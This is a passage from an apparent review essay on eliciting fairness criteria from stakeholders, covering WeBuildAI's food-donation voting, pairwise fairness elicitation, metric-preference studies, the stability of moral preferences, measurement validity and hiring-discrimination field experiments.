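B wins with four points, ahead of A with three and C with two. Each pantry is one voter's favourite, but B is nobody's last choice.

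All but one participant wanted to weight votes by role. On average, they gave the charity's staff 46% of the voting power, recipient organizations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. If the three votes in the example count 46, 24 and 19, A gets 2 × 46 + 19 = 111 points, B gets 46 + 24 + 2 × 19 = 108, and C gets 48, so the food now goes to the nearby pantry. In the real system, three employees shared 46 votes and eight recipient organizations shared 24, so one employee's vote counted about as much as those of five recipient organizations. Participants justified the staff's larger share by their knowledge of the whole operation. That is a reason to listen to staff, but it doesn't obviously justify letting them outvote the people who need the food.

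The Borda rule has another weakness. If the volunteer agreed with the dispatcher (A, B, C) and the pantry worker ranked the pantries B, C, A, then A and B would tie with four points each. Yet two of the three voters would prefer A to B, and A would win if C were closed that day.

### Results on past donations

The combined algorithm recommends twelve organizations for each donation, and a dispatcher makes the final choice. To test it, Lee and colleagues used it to allocate 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its allocations with the dispatchers' own.

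| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations per organization, from 0 to 100 | 68 | 42 |
| Median number of donations per organization | 2 | 4 |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread donations more evenly and sent more to poor areas without lengthening the drives. Choosing recipients at random was more equal still, with a Gini index of 32, but it ignores need.

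The test was a simulation. It excluded organizations that were closed or did not handle the type of food, but it did not allow for recipients turning down donations or volunteers declining trips. Dispatchers had to deal with both kinds of refusal, which may explain part of their longer distances. The test also did not compare the algorithm with one that experts had designed alone. An engineer who gave points for poverty and for weeks without a donation might have done as well, so the results are better evidence that the algorithm works than that participation improved it.

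The clearest benefit of participation was that people learned from one another's models. F2, an employee, found that volunteers cared less about travel time than she had assumed, and suspected she had mostly heard from those who complained. But V6, a volunteer, trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and food access.

### Which pairs deserve equal treatment

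Lee and colleagues learned a complete rule for allocating food, whereas *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2020) uses people's judgements only to limit what a model may do. A participant sees two individuals and says that both should get the same result, that a particular one should do at least as well as the other, or that neither condition applies. This form of individual fairness does not require anyone to write down a formula for similarity.

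A computer then looks for the model with the lowest error that respects these judgements:

E[h(xᵢ)] − E[h(xⱼ)] ≤ γ + αᵢⱼ for every pair

(1/|A|) Σ wᵢⱼ αᵢⱼ ≤ η

E[h(x)] is person x's chance of a favourable decision, and wᵢⱼ is the share of participants who said that j should do at least as well as i. A judgement that two people should be treated alike counts towards both wᵢⱼ and wⱼᵢ. The researchers allow i's chance to exceed j's by up to γ for any pair. Any excess is αᵢⱼ, and its average over the |A| pairs that participants judged, weighted by wᵢⱼ, must not exceed η.

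Suppose a lender's model gives Ana a 70% chance of a loan and Ben 40%, and half the participants said Ben should do at least as well as Ana. If γ is 0.1, the gap of 0.3 is 0.2 too large, and the pair adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the sum. If participants judged 20 pairs and the other 19 add nothing, the average is 0.005. The model passes if η is 0.01 but fails if η is zero.

Jung and colleagues prove that their algorithm comes close to the best possible model on the training data. Its error is at most 2ν higher, and it exceeds the limits by at most (1 + 2ν)/C, where the researchers choose ν and C. (The paper allows a separate C for each limit.) For n people, this takes the following number of rounds of training:

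T = ((2C√(ln n) + C) / ν)²

With ν = 0.01, C = 100 and the 5,829 people in the data, the formula requires 4.7 billion rounds to guarantee that the error is within two percentage points of the best and that the limits hold to within about one point. In a typical run the algorithm settled after 1,000 rounds, so the guarantee is very pessimistic. Another theorem shows that if the sample contains enough people and enough judged pairs, the average violation among new people will probably be close to that in the sample. Neither result guarantees that the model will be accurate or that the judgements are fair.

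In the accompanying study, 43 undergraduates judged 50 random pairs of defendants from Florida. They saw each defendant's age, sex, race and criminal record, and said whether a model that predicts reoffending should treat the two equally. Without their judgements, the best model was wrong 32% of the time. Some students' judgements could be largely respected with little extra error, but respecting others' pushed the error steadily towards 50%, no better than tossing a coin. The number of pairs a student wanted treated equally explained only part of this difference. Among students who chose about 16 pairs, errors differed by almost eight percentage points.

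Jung and colleagues stress that the students were not affected stakeholders, so defendants might have answered differently. The method also records only comparisons between pairs, so a defendant who objects to being scored at all could not say so.

### Demographic parity: 80% or nobody

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, used people's choices to find out which existing fairness metric best matches their judgements. They showed online workers ten invented people, with only each person's gender, race, true outcome and the predictions of two algorithms. The workers said which algorithm was more discriminatory and why. One hundred workers judged predictions of reoffending, and another hundred judged predictions of skin cancer.

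The software started by assuming that four metrics were equally likely to explain a person's choices, and updated the probabilities after each answer. Suppose somebody who cares about demographic parity would give a certain answer 70% of the time, and somebody who cares about one of the other three would give it 50% of the time. One such answer raises the probability of demographic parity from 25% to 32%, and ten in a row raise it to 91%. The software picked each question to distinguish between the metrics as quickly as possible, so 20 questions were enough. It counted a person as matched when one metric's probability exceeded 80%.

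| What should be equal between groups | Reoffending | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Share predicted positive (demographic parity) | 80% | 73% |
| Overall accuracy | 0% | 3% |
| Share of positive predictions that are wrong | 2% | 0% |
| Share of true positives that the algorithm misses | 4% | 0% |
| No match | 14% | 24% |

In *EARN Fairness*, by contrast, none of the 18 participants ranked demographic parity first. If 73% of people really preferred it, the probability of this happening by chance would be far below one in a billion.

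The main reason is probably the choice of metrics. In the credit study, 18 of the 20 first choices went to conditional statistical parity, counterfactual fairness and consistency, and Srivastava and colleagues tested none of these. Their participants could hardly have applied them, because they knew nothing about a defendant's record or a patient's health. The credit study included two of the other metrics in the table under different names, equal opportunity and the outcome test, but these got only one first choice between them. The results are therefore compatible, since people may prefer to compare similar people when they can, and turn to demographic parity when they know only gender and race.

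The task also matters, because people can check demographic parity by counting predictions, but must compare each prediction with the truth to check the other three metrics. One participant whom the software matched with demographic parity explained that an algorithm "expected only black females to reoffend", without mentioning whether they did. When Srivastava and colleagues calculated the metrics on behalf of another 20 people per scenario, demographic parity matched 17 of them for reoffending but only 9, less than half, for skin cancer. They still conclude that their finding held.

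Choosing demographic parity also required no loss of accuracy in these tests, because the two algorithms were always equally accurate. In a separate survey, people chose between algorithms that were more accurate overall and algorithms that were equally accurate for women and men, and they gave overall accuracy more weight when lives were at stake. Lending may also make people think about merit. Srivastava and colleagues cite a study of loan decisions in which people preferred to divide approval in proportion to each applicant's chance of being the best choice.

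The samples probably explain less. The online workers were younger and more liberal than the US population, and most participants in the credit study were graduates. But for reoffending, 77% of people without a degree were matched with demographic parity, compared with 79% of the rest, and the shares were 74% for conservatives and 80% for liberals. A good test would be to show people the same ten defendants with their criminal records and add conditional statistical parity to the list of definitions.

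Srivastava and colleagues call their work descriptive, but they also argue that the most appropriate metric is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that this treats people as good judges of what is actually fair. The objection is convincing if the aim is to discover the right metric, but weaker if people are consulted because they have a right to a say. In that case, though, defendants and patients should have judged the algorithms.

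### What a choice cannot express

Choices are much easier to collect than interviews. Srivastava and colleagues questioned 200 people in their main experiments without having to read transcripts and decide which formula each person meant.

However, people can make the same choice for different reasons. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should get a donated kidney for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*. Most thought time on the waiting list mattered. Some took it as a sign of urgency, others as a measure of how long the patient had suffered, and others thought that those who had waited longest should go first. If a new treatment made waiting safe, the first reason would no longer apply, but the last still would. A model that had learned only a weight for waiting time would not capture this difference.

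Researchers also decide in advance which factors people can use. Lee and colleagues left out the type of organization because it might reveal the clients' race, age or gender and lead to biased answers. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant nobody could say that a food pantry should come before an animal shelter, even though an animal shelter was one of the recipients that took part.

Someone may also reject both options, as Samantha Robertson and Niloufar Salehi objected in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020). A pantry worker might think the charity should split a carload or ask donors for more food, but every option in *WeBuildAI* gave the whole donation to one recipient. Participants thought aloud during the task, so the researchers could hear such ideas, but the models could not learn them.

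### Do people give the same answer twice?

Most studies of this kind ask each question only once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had people choose between pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and repeated six of the pairs throughout. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse. They gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time for the three easy pairs and 86–88% of the time for the three controversial ones.

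That is less stable than it sounds. Someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on this measure, because it counts whichever answer comes up more often. And if someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, their answers in two surveys will differ 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

People took longer over their unusual answers, so carelessness does not seem to be the main cause. They wavered most when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores. These cases also show the most about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other, so researchers can't simply leave them out.

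Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session. Two models of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible pairs, hardly more than the 73% for models of different people. Some of the disagreement comes from the method, because models of an imaginary person who always followed one fixed rule agreed on only 89%. The nine-point difference between 80% and 89% suggests that real people changed how they decided.

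*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the problem in a larger test. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers to repeated pairs 6–20% of the time on average. Models made more mistakes about people whose answers were less stable, and those mistakes increased over time. Some people came to rely on fewer factors, while others varied without any clear pattern. A developer should follow a changed answer if the person reconsidered but not if they were tired, and the choices alone often don't show which it was.

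### Simple formulas and actual reasoning

In the interviews about kidneys, 10 of the 20 people used cut-offs or other rules that a weighted sum cannot reproduce. For example, some thought waiting time mattered only after about five years, when the risk of dying on dialysis rises. A weighted sum treats the difference between one year and four the same as the difference between four years and seven, but these people would care only about the second. Four people changed their minds during the interview, and six were unsure of some of their answers.

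Lee and colleagues tried more complicated models for food donations, but weighted sums predicted people's choices best. This does not show that people think in weighted sums, because a complicated model can easily fit chance variation when there are so few answers per person. Participants gave 40 to 50 answers at first, and 13 of them later gave another 50 to 100. The rules people wrote themselves often had steps, though some participants preferred the smoother learned version when they saw both.

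Interview answers may be no more stable than choices. Kaya and Bogers, and Smith and colleagues, met their participants only once, so nobody knows whether the job seekers or dating app users would have said the same a week later. Researchers could combine the two methods by repeating a few pairs after a week and interviewing people about the answers that changed. R2 could then have said which of his choices he considered mistakes before a model learned from them.

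## From what people say to a formula

In the food donation study, a computer worked out each formula from people's choices. After an interview or a workshop, somebody has to work it out by hand from a sentence such as "everyone who is qualified should have the same chance". Kaya and Bogers did this for the people they interviewed in Denmark, while the dating app users did it themselves. Either way, turning a sentence into a fairness criterion requires six decisions.

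### Six decisions

| Decision | Possible answers in hiring | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Which good or harm to count | A place on a shortlist, an interview, a reason for a rejection | Participants suggest, researchers select |
| Whom to compare | Women and men, mothers and other women | Researchers, often from a list of protected attributes |
| What the people compared must have in common | A diploma, the ability to do the job | Participants in general terms, researchers in detail |
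| Which data to use | CVs, test results, recruiters' past decisions | Researchers and whoever owns the data |
| Which threshold to apply | Five percentage points, the 0.8 rule | Participants if somebody asks them, otherwise researchers or nobody |
| How to combine conflicting answers | A vote, an average, a separate metric for each group | Researchers |

Participants have the most influence over which good or harm to consider, because they bring up their own grievances. They have the least influence over the data, which can undo what they decided earlier. If a company records diplomas but not ability, "qualified" will come to mean "has a diploma", whatever the speaker meant. Participants also seldom decide how to combine answers, though those in the food donation study did set the voting weights.

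Truong and colleagues put the first three decisions into a single condition, which they adapted from earlier work on predictive systems:

F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

Here b is the benefit or harm, and F is its distribution, meaning how many people get how much of it. The morally decisive factors, d, are those that justify treating people differently. The groups s and s′ differ only in morally arbitrary factors, which do not justify different treatment. Among people with the same d, the benefit or harm must be distributed the same way in both groups.

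The two kinds of factor are often hard to separate, even though the condition is clear. Truong and colleagues give the example of a paid subscription, which looks like a fair reason for better service but can exclude poorer users. They suggest either weakening correlations like this one or setting a threshold, which someone also has to choose, for when the factor still counts as decisive.

### One sentence, three formulas

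Suppose that 100 men (group A) and 100 women (group B) apply to an employer, who interviews everyone with the relevant diploma. In each group, 60 people could do the job. All 60 capable men hold the diploma, but only 30 of the capable women do, and nobody else has one. Does everyone who is qualified have the same chance?

The speaker may have meant that gender should make no difference to the decision. The simple version of counterfactual fairness expresses this:

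p(X, woman) = p(X, man) for every applicant

The employer passes, because it looks only at diplomas.

The speaker may also have thought of a diploma as what makes a person qualified. The formula is then conditional statistical parity, with the diploma as the legitimate feature:

P(Ŷ = 1 | diploma, A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | diploma, B)

The employer passes again. It interviews 100% of diploma holders in both groups, and nobody without a diploma in either.

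But "qualified" can also mean able to do the job. That makes the formula equal opportunity, where Y = 1 means that a person is capable:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, B)

Now the employer fails badly, because it interviews all 60 capable men (100%) but 30 of the 60 capable women (50%).

An employer can satisfy equal opportunity and still fail one of the other two formulas. If the employer found a good test of ability and interviewed all 120 capable people, it would invite 30 of the 70 women without a diploma (43%) and none of the 40 men without one, which would violate conditional statistical parity. To satisfy both formulas, the employer would also have to invite about 17 men who can't do the job.

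The choice of data can hide all this. An analyst with no record of ability might use the diploma as a stand-in. The measured gap in equal opportunity would then fall from 50 percentage points to zero, even though no more women would get interviews.

It would have helped to follow up by asking whether someone who can do the job but has no diploma should get the same chance. The Danish interviewees disagreed about what counted as a qualification, so researchers can't assume they know the answer.

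### Measuring something nobody can observe

The diploma problem is an old one in the social sciences. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) distinguish a construct, which can't be observed directly, from its operationalization, the observable quantity that stands in for it. They argue that many of the harms discussed in the literature on algorithmic fairness come from a mismatch between the two. For example, some US health programmes use predicted cost as a stand-in for need when choosing patients for extra care. Black patients had less access to care, so they had cost less than white patients with comparable needs. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black.

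A measure should first be reliable, which means it gives similar results when the construct has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher with 26 years' experience whose official effectiveness score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. They then list seven kinds of validity. The table applies these to conditional statistical parity with the diploma as the legitimate feature, assuming the speaker meant ability.

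| Kind of validity | What to ask | The diploma formula |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A perfect score does, until somebody mentions the 30 women |
| Content | Does the measure cover what people mean? | It leaves out ability without a diploma |
| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same thing? | A work test would reveal a gap of 50 points |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else? | It may reflect who could afford to study |
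| Predictive | Does it predict related facts outside the formula? | It wrongly suggests that capable women and men will do equally well |
| Hypothesis | Does it support well-founded hypotheses? | It would show no disadvantage even if colleges had turned women away |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Employers may stop considering anyone without a diploma |

In co-design, researchers can ask participants whether a formula captures what they meant, a check they don't have when they use income to measure socioeconomic status. This mainly helps with content validity. Convergent validity is harder to establish, because a second metric may share the first one's fault. Jacobs and Wallach make this point about COMPAS, a tool US courts use to predict reoffending. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that also treat arrests as a stand-in for crimes, but that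 agreement wouldn't show that the scores are valid.

*Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) makes such an assessment of a measure of gender bias in search rankings, using both argument and experiment.

The harder disputes are about the construct itself. Whether a diploma is good evidence of ability is a question of measurement, but more data will not settle whether capable people without one deserve the same chance, because that is a question of values. ProPublica called COMPAS unfair because it wrongly rated Black defendants high risk more often than white ones. Its maker replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Jacobs and Wallach think the two sides held different ideas of fairness, and that arguing in formulas hid this from the people most likely to be affected.

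### Stereotypes in generated text

Generative AI makes measurement even harder because a chatbot's answers are open-ended and there may be no yes-or-no decision to count. Truong and colleagues examined three metrics for harmful stereotypes. The first counts words that distinguish descriptions of a marginalized group from those of a dominant group. The second compares how positive a text is when only one detail of the prompt changes, such as "baker" to "accountant". The third scores each word using a list of emotional scores compiled by psychologists.

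All three are meant to measure stereotyping, but their scales aren't comparable and none comes with a threshold. They also don't account for factors that could decide whether a difference is morally wrong. If a model writes a gloomier story about a janitor than about an office worker, the difference could reflect contempt for janitors or an accurate picture of their pay and hours. The right threshold also depends on the setting. A chatbot that is offensive 1% of the time might be acceptable as a general assistant but not in mental health support.

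Truong and colleagues recommend checking with affected communities whether the outputs a metric flags are harmful. This is good advice, but their paper is a conceptual analysis, so it doesn't show that metrics designed this way are better.

### Can any formula be enough?

Some critics think better measurement would not be enough. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that mathematics cannot capture the full meaning of fairness, because fairness is procedural, contextual and contestable.

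Their example of procedure is an employer who fires somebody, which is illegal if the reason is race but may be legal otherwise, though the outcome is the same. The 0.8 rule is likewise only the first step in a US discrimination case. The employer can respond that its test is job-related and necessary, and the applicant can then point to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to use. In the diploma example, a court could therefore ask whether the job needs a diploma.

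Context matters because the same distinction can be wrongful in one setting and harmless in another. Norms are also contestable, meaning that people can change them through campaigns, elections and court cases, whereas code fixes one answer until somebody rewrites it.

Some evidence suggests that people care about things the usual formulas omit. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), 85 participants preferred equal accuracy across groups when the groups performed equally or when the participants had no information about performance. But their judgements also depended on what they thought had caused a disparity. Someone who believes that colleges turned women away may judge the diploma rule differently from someone who believes that women preferred other courses, although the numbers are the same. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026) extends the objection to procedural metrics,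 which it describes as more inclusive but still "confined to mathematical logic".

The best reply is that an explicit formula at least forces somebody to make important choices openly, where others can criticize them. Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019) point out in *Roles for Computing in Social Change* that a vague standard, such as "the best interests of the child", leaves such choices to officials whom nobody can easily check.

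They illustrate this with subsidies for households at risk of financial ruin. Suppose there is money for only one household, and it would cut X's risk from 30% to 10% or Y's from 60% to 50%. An agency that wants the fewest ruined households should help X, while one that wants to protect the worst-off should help Y. Both could have described their aim as "preventing hardship", so the difference becomes clear only when they write the aim as a formula.

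Abebe and colleagues also describe tools that predict whether defendants will miss a court date. Many people miss one because they have no transport or are confused about the time, but the legal concern is with those who would flee or commit violence. Critics could identify this mismatch because the tools' developers had to define what the tools predicted.

The reply has limits, some of which Abebe and colleagues concede. People often choose the formula to fit the available data, and metrics turn into targets, as the 0.8 rule has for some employers. *Fair by design* (2024) warns that organizations can game statistical parity by picking people from certain groups just to meet it on paper. The employer in the example could interview 30 more women at random and hire none of them.

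Selbst and colleagues do not reject mathematics either, but they want designers to ask whose problem each definition solves. The two positions therefore differ mostly over how often affected people get to dispute a formula in practice. In Amsterdam, journalists needed access to the code to show how much the city's choice of metric mattered. Welfare recipients who never see a formula, or can't follow it, can challenge it no more easily than an official's hunch.

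### Checking the translation

The simplest way to check a formula is to show it to the participants. This works poorly if they see only symbols or a friendly paraphrase. In the study of self-written credit criteria, one person's formula didn't require what that person wanted, and nobody seems to have noticed. Participants would be more likely to catch such a mistake if they saw a model that satisfied the formula and the people it rejected.

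Researchers can also show people cases on which the candidate formulas disagree, but they must choose these cases deliberately. In the diploma example, only 30 of the 200 applicants are capable people without a diploma, so a randomly chosen applicant would be uninformative 85% of the time. In the study of online workers' views on reoffending and skin cancer, software similarly picked the questions that best separated four metrics. But this method finds only the best match among the candidates, so it cannot show that the right formula was missing.

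A third check is to have another team map the same transcripts without seeing the first team's work. Jacobs and Wallach leave agreement between raters out of their account because it matters less for quantitative methods. Translating interviews is a qualitative judgement, however, so here it matters a great deal. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

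Suppose two teams each assign 20 remarks to conditional statistical parity or to some other metric, and agree on 14, or 70%. If both choose conditional statistical parity 60% of the time, they would agree on 52% by chance (0.6² + 0.4²). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is then (0.70 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.38. That is weak agreement for choosing a formula that might determine who gets a job. Researchers often report kappa for the coding of interviews, but there seems to be no published example for the step from codes to fairness metrics.

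### Do people understand the metrics?

These checks mean little if participants misunderstand what they are approving. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) used two online surveys to test how well non-experts understand such metrics. They presented each metric as a rule that a manager had to follow, then asked nine questions about it, such as whether the rule always lets the manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants.

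In the first survey, 147 people answered questions about demographic parity and got 6.2 out of 9 right on average. Of the 146 who said how they had answered, 57 had relied at least partly on their own ideas of fairness instead of the rule. In the second survey, 349 people each saw one of four rules, and the average score was 53%. Seven of the nine original questions had two possible answers, so 53% is not far above what guessing would produce.

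People with a degree scored 14 percentage points higher than those who had not finished high school. Scores were 11 points lower for the hardest rule, which required equal shares of qualified men and women to be turned down, than for demographic parity. This rule is mathematically the same as equal opportunity, because if equal shares are turned down, equal shares get an offer. Wording the rule in terms of who gets an offer might make it easier to understand, but Saha and colleagues did not test that. Their comparison is also rough, because only four of the nine questions were consistent enough to keep for this rule, compared with seven or eight for the others.

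In the first survey, people who understood a rule better tended to like it less. Those who disagreed with demographic parity had an average comprehension score of 7.0, compared with 5.5 for those who agreed with it. The relationship was very weak in the second survey, but researchers should still be careful about treating approval as informed consent.

Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, gave 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers FairAware, a dashboard showing four metrics for software that suggests vacancies to job seekers. The researchers had built biases into artificial data, so they knew the right answers. After about 17 minutes of tasks, the median score on a comprehension test rose only from 39.6% to 43.2%, and the human resources employees did no better than the job seekers.

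Yet 42 of the 70 participants correctly named the group that fared worst on an attribute of their choice. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically naming an attribute such as gender instead of a group, and the remaining 14 gave answers that were wrong or too vague. Those who spent longer on the tasks did better, but comprehension scores did not predict success. The dashboard shows the worst-scoring groups at a glance, so people could find them without knowing what the metrics meant.

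How well people felt they understood the dashboard was a poor guide to their test scores. The correlation between the two was only 0.26, compared with 0.51 between how well people felt they understood the dashboard and their prior familiarity with fairness metrics.

The people who wrote their own credit criteria did much better on their test than the FairAware participants did on theirs, but they had a researcher's help and multiple-choice questions, which are easier to guess. The FairAware participants worked alone online, and six of their nine questions required written answers. A researcher's help probably makes a real difference, though the two studies differ in too many ways to say how much.

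Verheyden and colleagues propose short quizzes within such tools, with an explanation when someone answers incorrectly, which seems sensible. Their suggestion to give more weight to people who understand the metrics is much more questionable. If education predicts comprehension, as Saha and colleagues found, this would reduce the influence of people with less schooling, who may be the most likely to lose out in hiring. A low score is a reason to explain the metric again, or to ask about cases instead.

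### Helping practitioners choose a metric

The people who build these systems also find the choice hard. For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 practitioners who work on recommender systems at seven large technology companies. The practitioners struggled to define fairness when users and providers wanted different things. They also had little time for the work and lacked a common vocabulary with their legal and data teams.

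Some decision aids start with questions. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) lists several, including what is unfair, who is responsible for the unfairness, what harm results and where the system under evaluation ends. The last question would be useful in the diploma example, because a team would have to decide whether the colleges that award the diplomas are part of the problem.

Asking which mistake does the most damage can narrow the choice further. Selbst and colleagues note that inviting an unsuitable candidate may only make a little extra work for an employer, while a wrongful rejection can end the candidate's chances. That is a reason to choose equal opportunity. In criminal justice, a wrongful high-risk rating can keep someone locked up, which is a reason to choose predictive equality.

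Smith developed a prototype aid with practitioners at Spotify. It covers categories of metrics for consumers and for providers, so it leaves the exact formula, data and threshold for later. In her dissertation, Smith calls the realistic aim "pragmatic fairness", an evaluation that is imperfect but satisfactory within a company's constraints. Few teams could do more, but the people affected should have a say in what counts as satisfactory.

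FairAware lets users weight each metric with sliders and combines the results into one score. Its impact ratio would flag the diploma rule, since women's selection rate is half of men's (30% compared with 60%). Its "what-if" metric, which changes only a person's gender, would show no problem. A user who gave nearly all the weight to "what-if" could therefore make the rule look fair. Fourteen participants named the slider page the most helpful part of the dashboard, and 11 named it the least helpful, generally because they did not yet understand the metrics.

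An aid that offers only existing metrics will always recommend one of them, even if what a job seeker wants is "a decent reject".

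## What interviews can and cannot show about lived unfairness

Kaya and Bogers learned that job seekers wanted "a decent reject" by asking them. Nothing in Jobindex's database would have revealed this. Testimony like this can reveal harms that nobody logged and explain why a treatment hurt. It is much weaker evidence of what caused the treatment or how many other people received it.

### What testimony adds to the records

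A field experiment in New York shows how much a record can miss. For *Discrimination in a Low-Wage Labor Market*, Pager, Western and Bonikowski (2009) sent teams of testers, young men with equivalent invented CVs, to apply for 340 entry-level jobs in 2004. Each team had one white, one Latino and one Black member. The researchers counted every callback or job offer as a positive response, and the testers wrote down what happened at each visit.

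The notes describe harms that the count missed. A Latino tester whose CV showed sales experience applied to a clothing shop as a sales associate, and the shop offered him a stockroom job instead. This offer counts as a success in the data. By comparing the notes, the researchers found 23 more cases in which employers had steered one tester, but not the whole team, towards a better or worse job. Black testers ended up with a worse job nine times, Latino testers five times and white testers once.

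At a warehouse, an employee told the applicants, including three testers, that there would be no interviews that day. She then motioned for the testers to come back, sent the Black tester away again, and asked the other two to start work that afternoon. The data record his unsuccessful application. His account also shows that she singled him out, which may hurt more than losing the job.

People's stories can also suggest which comparison to make, as the Danish employees' accounts of customers who didn't want mothers of small children did.

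### Why ten unanswered applications prove little

Job seekers see their own results and hardly anybody else's. Suppose employers call back 30% of applicants from group A and 20% of equally qualified applicants from group B. The chance that ten applications bring no callback at all is:

group A: 0.7¹⁰ = 2.8%

group B: 0.8¹⁰ = 10.7%

Getting no callbacks is unusual in both groups, so an applicant who gets none can't conclude much from it. About 89% of people in group B get at least one callback and may think nothing is wrong. Comparing results with one friend from the other group hardly helps, because if each sends ten applications, the friend in group B will do at least as well about 40% of the time.

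With 1,000 applications from each group, we would expect about 300 callbacks for one group and 200 for the other. That gap of ten percentage points would have a margin of error of about four points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. With only 100 applications from each group, the margin would be about 12 points, wider than the gap.

Applicants can learn something about their own chances from a very long run of failures. Derek Mobley, who is suing Workday, reports more than 100 failed applications. If his success rate were 20%, the probability of a hundred failures in a row would be less than one in a billion, so his actual rate must have been far lower. But he cannot tell from the number alone whether employers were reacting to his age, to something else in his record or to the kind of job he applied for.

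The New York results show the same problem with real employers. The table covers the 171 jobs for which no tester claimed a criminal record. The values in the last column are calculated from the measured rates using the formula above.

| Tester | Callback or job offer | Chance of ten applications with neither |
|---|---|---|
| White | 31.0% | 2.4% |
| Latino | 25.2% | 5.5% |
| Black | 15.2% | 19.2% |

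Black testers were half as likely as white testers to get a positive response, yet the testers rarely noticed clear signs of prejudice. At one shop, the Black and Latino testers were told that the job had just been filled, but the white tester, who applied last, got it. The answer the first two received was ordinary, and it looked suspicious only alongside the white tester's report. Interviews with rejected applicants alone would not have included that report.

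### Not knowing whether it was discrimination

Psychologists use the term "attributional ambiguity" for uncertainty about whether prejudice caused an experience. Cuevas, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *The cost of doubt*, asked 1,810 US adults whether something bad had happened to them in the past six months that might or might not have been racial discrimination. Of the Black respondents, 26.6% said yes, compared with 20.7% of Hispanic and 4.4% of white respondents.

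People who said yes also scored about 1.5 points higher on a 5-to-20 scale of depressive symptoms, after the researchers adjusted for income, education and other characteristics. A single survey can't show which came first, since depressed people may dwell more on ambiguous events. Still, the doubt is itself a burden, and it falls mostly on minorities. Researchers miss it if they only ask whether someone has experienced discrimination and don't offer "don't know" as an answer, which about a fifth of the Danish job seekers chose.

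People also differ in how they explain ambiguous treatment. In an experiment reported in *The role of psychological attribution in responses to weight stigma*, people with obesity received negative but ambiguous feedback from a partner. Those who had experienced more weight discrimination in daily life were more likely to attribute the feedback to their appearance. They may have been too quick to see prejudice, or experience may have taught them to recognize it. Either way, an interviewer who hears "it was because of my weight" learns about the person's past as well as the event.

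### More discrimination against the group than against oneself

People tend to report more discrimination against their group than against themselves. *The impact of perceived ethnic discrimination on mental health* found this among adolescents of Turkish background in Germany. In *"Cat Ladies" and "Mama's Boys"*, single women reported about as much discrimination against themselves as single men did, but more against single women as a group.

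People can report more discrimination against their group than against themselves without anyone being mistaken. If employers unfairly pass over ten of 100 women, all 100 can truthfully say that employers discriminate against women, and 90 can truthfully say that it hasn't happened to them. But if the same women accurately rated, on one scale, how much discrimination they face and how much the average woman in the group faces, the average of their personal ratings would equal the group rating. A higher group rating would mean that they were underrating the discrimination they face themselves or overrating what the average woman faces.

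*Do We Stand Together?* lists three explanations from earlier research. People may deny or play down their own disadvantage, exaggerate the group's disadvantage to encourage collective action, or judge themselves and the group by different information and with different motives. The callback example supports the third, because a gap that no individual can see in ten applications may be obvious in published statistics about the group.

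Some evidence also suggests that people play down discrimination. *Denial of Personal Racial Discrimination and Its Impact Among People of Color* reports on six focus groups with people who use drugs or alcohol. Some Asian men minimized their own experiences because they compared them with those of Black Americans, and one said that racism did not affect his chances of employment. Other participants became frustrated when the facilitators kept asking how they coped with discrimination. These participants were not necessarily all in denial, since some may have been treated well.

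According to *Perceived Discrimination and Stigma*, a person must notice an event and interpret it as discrimination before reporting it, and the process can stop at any step. This suggests that interviews underestimate discrimination. But *Do Members of Disadvantaged Groups Explain Group Status With Group Stereotypes?* cites a large body of research in which members of disadvantaged groups readily blamed discrimination for bad experiences, so researchers cannot correct for underreporting by adding a fixed amount. They can ask people how they and their group are treated, and use the answers to decide what to measure.

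### What employers said and what they did

Interviews may also fail to predict behaviour. Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian (2005) tested this with 350 employers in Milwaukee (summarized in Princeton University's *Employers not as open to hiring ex-cons as they claim*). They sent young men to apply for jobs, some with CVs that showed a drug conviction. Months later, they telephoned the same employers and asked how likely they were to hire an applicant with such a conviction. More than 60% said somewhat or very likely, whether the interviewer described the applicant as Black or white. In the earlier applications, 17% of the white applicants with a conviction and 5% of the Black ones had received a callback or an offer.

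The gap between 60% and 17% may overstate the employers' hypocrisy, because an employer can be willing to hire someone and still prefer another applicant. The difference by race is harder to dismiss. White applicants with a conviction did more than three times as well as Black ones, although the survey showed no difference by race.

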